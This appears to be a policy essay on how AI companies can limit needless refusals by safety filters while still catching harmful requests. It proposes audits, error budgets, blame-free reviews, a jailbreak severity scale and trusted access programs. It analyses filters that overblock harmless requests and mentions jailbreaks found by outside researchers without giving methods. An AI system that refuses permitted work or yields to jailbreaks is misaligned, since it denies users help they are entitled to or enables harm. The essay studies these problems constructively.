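A company can report both the share of harmless requests it blocks and the share of harmful requests it misses, and judge the same people by both. This raises *b*, because managers who used to see only the number of blocks now also see how often harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic's system cards already report both rates for its test prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an outside version on December 1, an index that tests models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. The index combines the two results but gives refusals more weight, because it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

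An index that measures both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones can still favor a model that refuses everything, depending on how it combines the two numbers. If the index adds them, with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 30% on answering harmless ones, a model that refuses everything scores 70. A model that answers every harmless request and refuses 55% of the harmful ones scores 68.5. Multiplying the numbers, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety in training, would give the first model zero. Even then, a company could raise its score by picking easy test prompts, so outsiders should write some of them and keep them secret until the test.

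A count of successes is a poor measure of how well a team is working, as American airport screening shows. Screeners found more than 2,200 guns in carry-on bags in 2014. The next year, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The Transportation Security Administration responded with stricter screening, and in the spring of 2016 the lines grew so long that thousands of passengers missed their flights. A shortage of screeners contributed to the delays, but a team that tests only for misses can easily reduce them by making its screening too strict.

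Test prompts also differ from what real users ask. Appeals come from real users, but only from those who bother to file them. A 2018 report by the US health department's inspector general found that private Medicare insurers overturned 75% of the denials that patients and doctors appealed, but that people appealed only about 1% of denials. In 2022 the same office had experts check a random sample of requests for advance approval of treatment that these insurers had refused, and found that 13% met Medicare's rules. The reports cover different years, but appeals were a poor guide to how many denials were wrong. A regulator would have estimated 75% by looking only at appealed cases, or less than 1% by dividing the reversals by all denials.

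An AI company could copy the random sample. Each week, software would pick several hundred blocked requests at random and hide the classifier's score. Reviewers from outside the safety team would then judge whether the system should have answered. This would also ease the problem Prat identified, that managers see decisions but rarely their consequences.

Random sampling is much less effective for finding misses. If ten requests in a million are harmful and a filter catches 99% of them, only about one allowed request in ten million is a miss, and a sample of 10,000 will almost never include one. Auditors should instead focus on requests that the classifier scored just below its threshold, and plant dangerous requests of their own, as the airport testers did.

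Audits require someone to read users' conversations. Anthropic's 30-day storage of business data was unpopular. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a replacement in which customers keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means Anthropic will need their help to find out which blocks were mistakes.

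Audits also have to account for changes in the rules. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company had decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. That decision was probably sensible, but it reduced false positives without making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Auditors could separate the effect of new rules from that of a better classifier by applying the old and new rules to the same sample of requests.

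A controlled trial can measure the benefit of a softer intervention, as Twitter's trial of prompts did. For some low-risk requests that it now blocks, a company could give a random half of users a safer answer, then compare how many users in each group got what they needed and how many went on to ask for something dangerous. The team could then report a measured result for its work on answers. It should choose the outcome in advance, or it will be tempted to report whichever one improved. Such a trial would be useless for biological weapons, because attacks are too rare to show up in it.

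### An error budget for needless blocks

In software companies, developers want to release new features, while the engineers who keep the service running would prefer to change as little as possible. Google manages this conflict with an error budget, described in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). If a service aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully, the budget is the 0.1% that may fail, and developers can use it for risky releases. Once they have used it up, releases stop until the service is reliable enough again. Because everyone agreed on the number beforehand, nobody has to argue about each release.

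A safety team could have a similar budget for false positives. Suppose a company receives ten million medical questions a month and allows its filter to needlessly block up to 50,000 of them, or 0.5%. This month the filter blocks 80,000. Reviewers judge 360 of a random sample of 400 blocked questions harmless, which implies about 72,000 needless blocks, give or take 2,400.

| Measure | Agreed limit | This month |
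|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | At most 50,000 | About 72,000 |
| Planted dangerous requests caught | At least 99% | 99.4% |

The team has clearly exceeded its budget, which triggers a review within, say, ten days. Until then, the team may widen the filter only in an emergency. The review can lead to retraining the filter, replacing some blocks with safer answers, or raising the budget, but an executive must sign a written reason for any increase. Whatever the outcome, the filter must still catch 99% of the planted requests. The team should also be able to meet the limits, for the reasons Karnofsky gave in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

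The budget could measure harm instead of the number of requests. If 1,000 of the needless blocks cut off people in distress, and each did 20 times the harm of an ordinary block, the month's total would equal 91,000 ordinary blocks.

A software team that exceeds its budget has to be more careful, whereas a safety team that does so comes under pressure to let more through. For biological weapons, exceeding the budget should trigger a review but never automatically loosen the filter.

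Many software companies have adopted error budgets, but most of the evidence for them comes from those companies' own accounts, and a budget for false positives at an AI company would be largely untested. A team could also evade the budget by replacing blocks with restrictions that the budget doesn't count. For example, the hidden safeguard that weakened some of Fable 5's answers in June 2026 would not have counted against a budget that covered only blocks. The budget should therefore also count fallbacks and deliberately weakened answers.

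### Reviews that do not look for a culprit

Other remedies reduce the blame staff expect for an honest mistake, which lowers *a*. Aviation has the longest experience with them. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington, DC, and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the mistake, and United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

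The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Flying has become far safer since then, but better radar and cockpit warnings also helped, so the reporting system's own effect is unclear. The evidence that protection makes people more willing to report is stronger. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. According to Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service, controllers reported 15 cases of aircraft getting too close to each other in the year before the change, and between 40 and 50 in the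 year after. The actual number of cases is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving many unreported.

An AI company could promise employees that promptly reporting their own mistakes will not hurt their performance reviews. After each serious incident, someone outside the team would write down what each person knew at the time, before the group discussed the outcome, which should reduce outcome bias. The group would then agree on repairs, each with a named owner and a deadline. The company should review harmful blocks the same way as harmful answers, because otherwise most incident reviews will lead to another filter.

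Anthropic already prohibits retaliation for reporting breaches of its scaling policy, but an engineer who wants to admit a personal error needs broader protection. Artinger and colleagues' experiment on managers offers limited evidence that broader protection would reduce defensive decisions. A careless employee might abuse the protection by reporting the same mistake every month. As in aviation, the company could refuse to protect deliberate violations and respond to repeated mistakes with retraining or a change of duties.

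### Telling the victim and paying early

Some hospitals have applied the same openness to patients. Under a program the University of Michigan developed in the early 2000s, staff tell a patient when something has gone wrong and investigate the cause. If the care was substandard, the hospital apologizes and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If the care was reasonable, the hospital explains why and defends its staff.

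Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after the change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The hospital's average monthly liability costs also fell by about 59%. However, malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, so the program probably caused only part of the improvement.

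A later study by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a program with similar hospitals. At some of the four, trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved relative to the comparison hospitals. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital's liability got worse. These results suggest at least that honesty with patients did not raise these hospitals' costs, which still matters because fear of lawsuits is a common reason for silence.

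The evidence on patient safety is more limited. Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that a similar program at a University of Illinois hospital nearly doubled incident reports and halved claims. More reports give a hospital more chances to prevent injuries, but they do not show that fewer patients were hurt.

In an AI company, such a program could cover both errors. The company might compensate a family misled by a chatbot about a medicine, and a small business that lost a week's work because a filter wrongly suspended its account. The company would bear more of both losses, and its staff would have less to fear from either. Compensating the business would be much easier because the company could confirm the mistake from its own records, whereas it might dispute for years whether a chatbot's answer caused an injury. A company could abuse the program by offering quick, small payments in return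 for silence, so regulators should still receive the facts of each case.

### Who decides, and for how long

A written forecast can protect a reviewer from being judged in hindsight. Before widening a filter, the filter's owner would record the estimated chance that a flagged request is harmful, how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one, and the alternatives considered. If a miss makes the news, managers can judge the decision by what the reviewer knew at the time. The record also helps to distinguish caution from self-protection. If a team writes that a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless block, its threshold for blocking should be a 1% chance of harm, so blocking everything above 0.1% contradicts its own estimate.

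Simonson and Staw (1992) ran a laboratory experiment on ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing product. Participants were less likely to persist when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. They were also less likely to persist when they set a minimum target in advance and planned to change course if the product missed it. The participants were students spending imaginary money, so they only roughly resemble a safety team, but staff who keep a bad filter are making a similar mistake.

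A team might invent estimates to fit a decision it has already made. Managers can discourage this by checking the estimates later. If a team expected 50 of 1,000 blocked requests to be harmful and an audit found two, its estimate was 25 times too high, and managers should trust its next one less.

Emergency filters could also have expiry dates. If staff widened a filter after a bad news story, the change would expire after 30 days unless someone renewed it, so the people who wanted to keep it would have to make the case. The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a discouraging precedent. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

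An expiry date makes a company decide again whether to keep a filter, but it doesn't ensure that the new decision is better. The company could require fresh audit results for each renewal. It could also switch from blocking to safer answers when a filter expires, so that forgetting to renew it doesn't remove all protection. Filters against mass-casualty weapons should stay in place until someone decides to remove them.

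Finally, one person could be responsible for both errors in each subject area. In many companies, a safety lead is responsible for missed harms and a product manager for lost customers, and the outcome depends on who has more influence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. A single owner would have to report both error rates together and defend the balance between them.

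This remedy has a sound theoretical basis but little direct evidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that it could backfire if the company measures only one of the errors well, because the owner will then neglect the other. It could also fail if the owner's bonus depends on revenue. Safety staff would therefore still need a way to take a dispute to the board.

### Grading jailbreaks on a common scale

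Companies also need outsiders to judge failures in proportion to the danger, or they will keep preparing for exaggerated blame. When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Two weeks after the order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

On June 30 Anthropic proposed four criteria for the common scale that it was drafting with its partners. A fuller draft from Anthropic, which SecurityBrief UK covered on July 3, turns them into a scale from 0 to 4:

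| Criterion | A high score means |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | An attacker can easily find the technique |

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops at level 0. One of the draft's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated level 0.

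By this standard, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would also score at or near level 0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things. If the government had accepted such a scale and agreed with the score, it would have had less reason to restrict the model, and Anthropic would have had less reason to add a filter that flagged routine programming. Anthropic also said that it would use the framework to decide how quickly to respond, and that it would start deploying protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class.

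The idea had spread by November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the scale that security teams use for software flaws. Experience with CVSS suggests that a shared scale does not guarantee consistent scores. When Wunder and colleagues (2024) asked 59 CVSS users to rate the same flaws a second time, 68% gave at least some of them a different severity.

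The draft framework guards against leniency by letting assessors use their discretion to raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but never to lower it. This also biases the final rating toward caution, and the scale has no way to rate the harm of a needless block.

The rule also does nothing about the provisional score, which the company can calculate for itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies have an incentive to play down their own failures. They want companies to publish the criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. Later, a clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected company, much as a center at Carnegie Mellon University has done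 for software flaws since 1988.

Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests companies' models and so has some interest in a larger role for outside testers. In July it published its own ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of breaking a safeguard is harder to inflate than a count of blocks. But a company could raise its rank by blocking more harmless requests, unless testers also measured how often it did so.

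### Checking who is asking

Trusted access loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. It changes a different part of the formula, the reviewer's estimate of *p*. Suppose 5% of unknown users who ask for attack code intend harm, but only 0.1% of verified security professionals do. With a fair threshold of 1%, the company should refuse the first group and help the second, even though their requests are identical.

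OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how this works with a request for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary users get a warning or an offer of something safer, such as a program that checks whether they are exposed. Verified defenders get a working exploit, but the model declines if they ask to run it against a live website. A more permissive version, available to a smaller group with stricter checks, carries out the attack on a test system. From June 2026, individuals with the most permissive access had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a stolen account would give an attacker the same privileges.

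Anthropic and OpenAI began at very different scales. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that about 40 organizations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was expanding its cyber defense program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A wider program helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

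In biology, both companies started on a small scale. OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers after considering their biosafety and security controls, but still blocks help with weapons. Anthropic developed a program with the US government. By September, it had enrolled the first scientists and planned to expand the program.

These programs show that AI companies can loosen a filter for some users without loosening it for everyone, but enrollment figures don't show how many attacks verified defenders prevented or how many members misused their access. The programs may also reduce the pressure on AI companies to fix the filters for everyone else. Large companies and well-known laboratories complain most effectively about needless blocks. Once they have their own access, the remaining complaints will come mostly from students and small organizations, who are easier to ignore.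 Auditors should therefore measure needless blocks separately for people outside the program.

### Risk reports and legal protection

A public risk report gives outsiders a whole argument to examine instead of a list of safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misaligned models into numbered claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes a section on what could make the argument wrong and another with Claude's review of the assessment. Critics can challenge a particular step, and the company can get credit for monitoring and security work that a count of blocks would leave out.

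A company can still write a report that flatters itself, or change its standards between reports. The August report has sections on updated thresholds for two dangerous abilities and changes to the company's rules for redaction and review. Listing these changes makes them easier to challenge, but readers still have to judge whether the company moved a threshold because of better evidence or because a model was about to cross it.

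Fear of lawsuits discourages this kind of candor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company's own record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Internal incident reviews, written forecasts and audits of missed harms would create such records. A legal safe harbor, which protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, could reduce this fear.

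Outside researchers need protection too, because searching for jailbreaks usually violates a company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 and publish it at an agreed time, but its program for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons requires secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk, since the open program followed the government's action over cyberattacks. If they are right, visibility shaped safety work here too, but in this case it made the company more open.

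If a safe harbor gave AI companies legal protection only when they blocked a request, they would probably block too much, just as online services removed too much material under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A better safe harbor would require companies to audit both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests and to fix serious errors promptly.

Broad protection has the opposite risk, because shielding a careless company from liability lowers *a* when it may already be too low. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism. Protecting only the contents of an internal review is safer, because victims can still sue over the harm.

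### Keeping flexibility from becoming an excuse

Nearly all of these remedies give companies more discretion, and critics can fairly object that companies will use that discretion to excuse weak safeguards. A company might describe a filter that misses attacks as "precise", or blame a rushed launch on "the system" so that no executive answers for it. The Future of Life Institute already says that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth".

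One protection is to set the limit on missed harms first. In the error budget above, the team can reduce needless blocks however it likes as long as the filter still catches 99% of planted dangerous requests. The limit should be stricter for weapons that could kill thousands, and no one should relax it because of customer frustration without outside review.

Someone other than the company should also choose and pay the people who check these limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those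 auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator or clearinghouse could assign the testers. Smokestack emissions are easier to measure than a chatbot's judgment, so the testers would sometimes disagree, but they would not depend on the companies they test for business. They should check for needless blocks as well as harmful responses that get through, or independent testing will only add to the pressure to block.

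| Remedy | Evidence where tried | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting both error rates | AI companies and an outside index use it; no trial of its effect on staff | Easy test prompts or changed rules |
| Appeals | Medicare insurers reversed most appealed denials, but few people appealed | Says little about people who give up |
| Random audits | Found that 13% of the Medicare denials checked were wrong | Almost never find rare misses |
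| Trials of softer measures | Twitter's prompts modestly reduced offensive replies | Cannot detect rare catastrophes |
| Error budget | Common in software; little tested for safety filters | Hidden blocks, or pressure to loosen a vital filter |
| Blame-free review | Danish controllers reported about three times as many close calls | Shelters carelessness |
| Disclosure and early payment | Fewer claims at some hospitals and no rise in costs; thin evidence on safety | Small payments in return for silence |
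| Written forecasts | Laboratory support for judging how people decide | Estimates invented to fit the decision |
| Expiry dates | Congress made most of the expiring Patriot Act powers permanent | Routine renewal or accidental lapse |
| One owner for both errors | Mostly theoretical | Neglect of the error that is harder to measure |
| Jailbreak severity scale | Still a proposal; users of a similar scale often change their ratings | Companies grade themselves |
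| Trusted access | Works at two companies; effects on attacks and defense unknown | Stolen accounts and neglect of ordinary users |
| Public risk reports | Early examples only | Shifting thresholds and selective disclosure |
| Legal safe harbors | Copyright law shows that the conditions shape behavior | Protection for careless companies |
| Independently paid auditors | More truthful reports and less pollution in Gujarat | More blocking if they check only misses |
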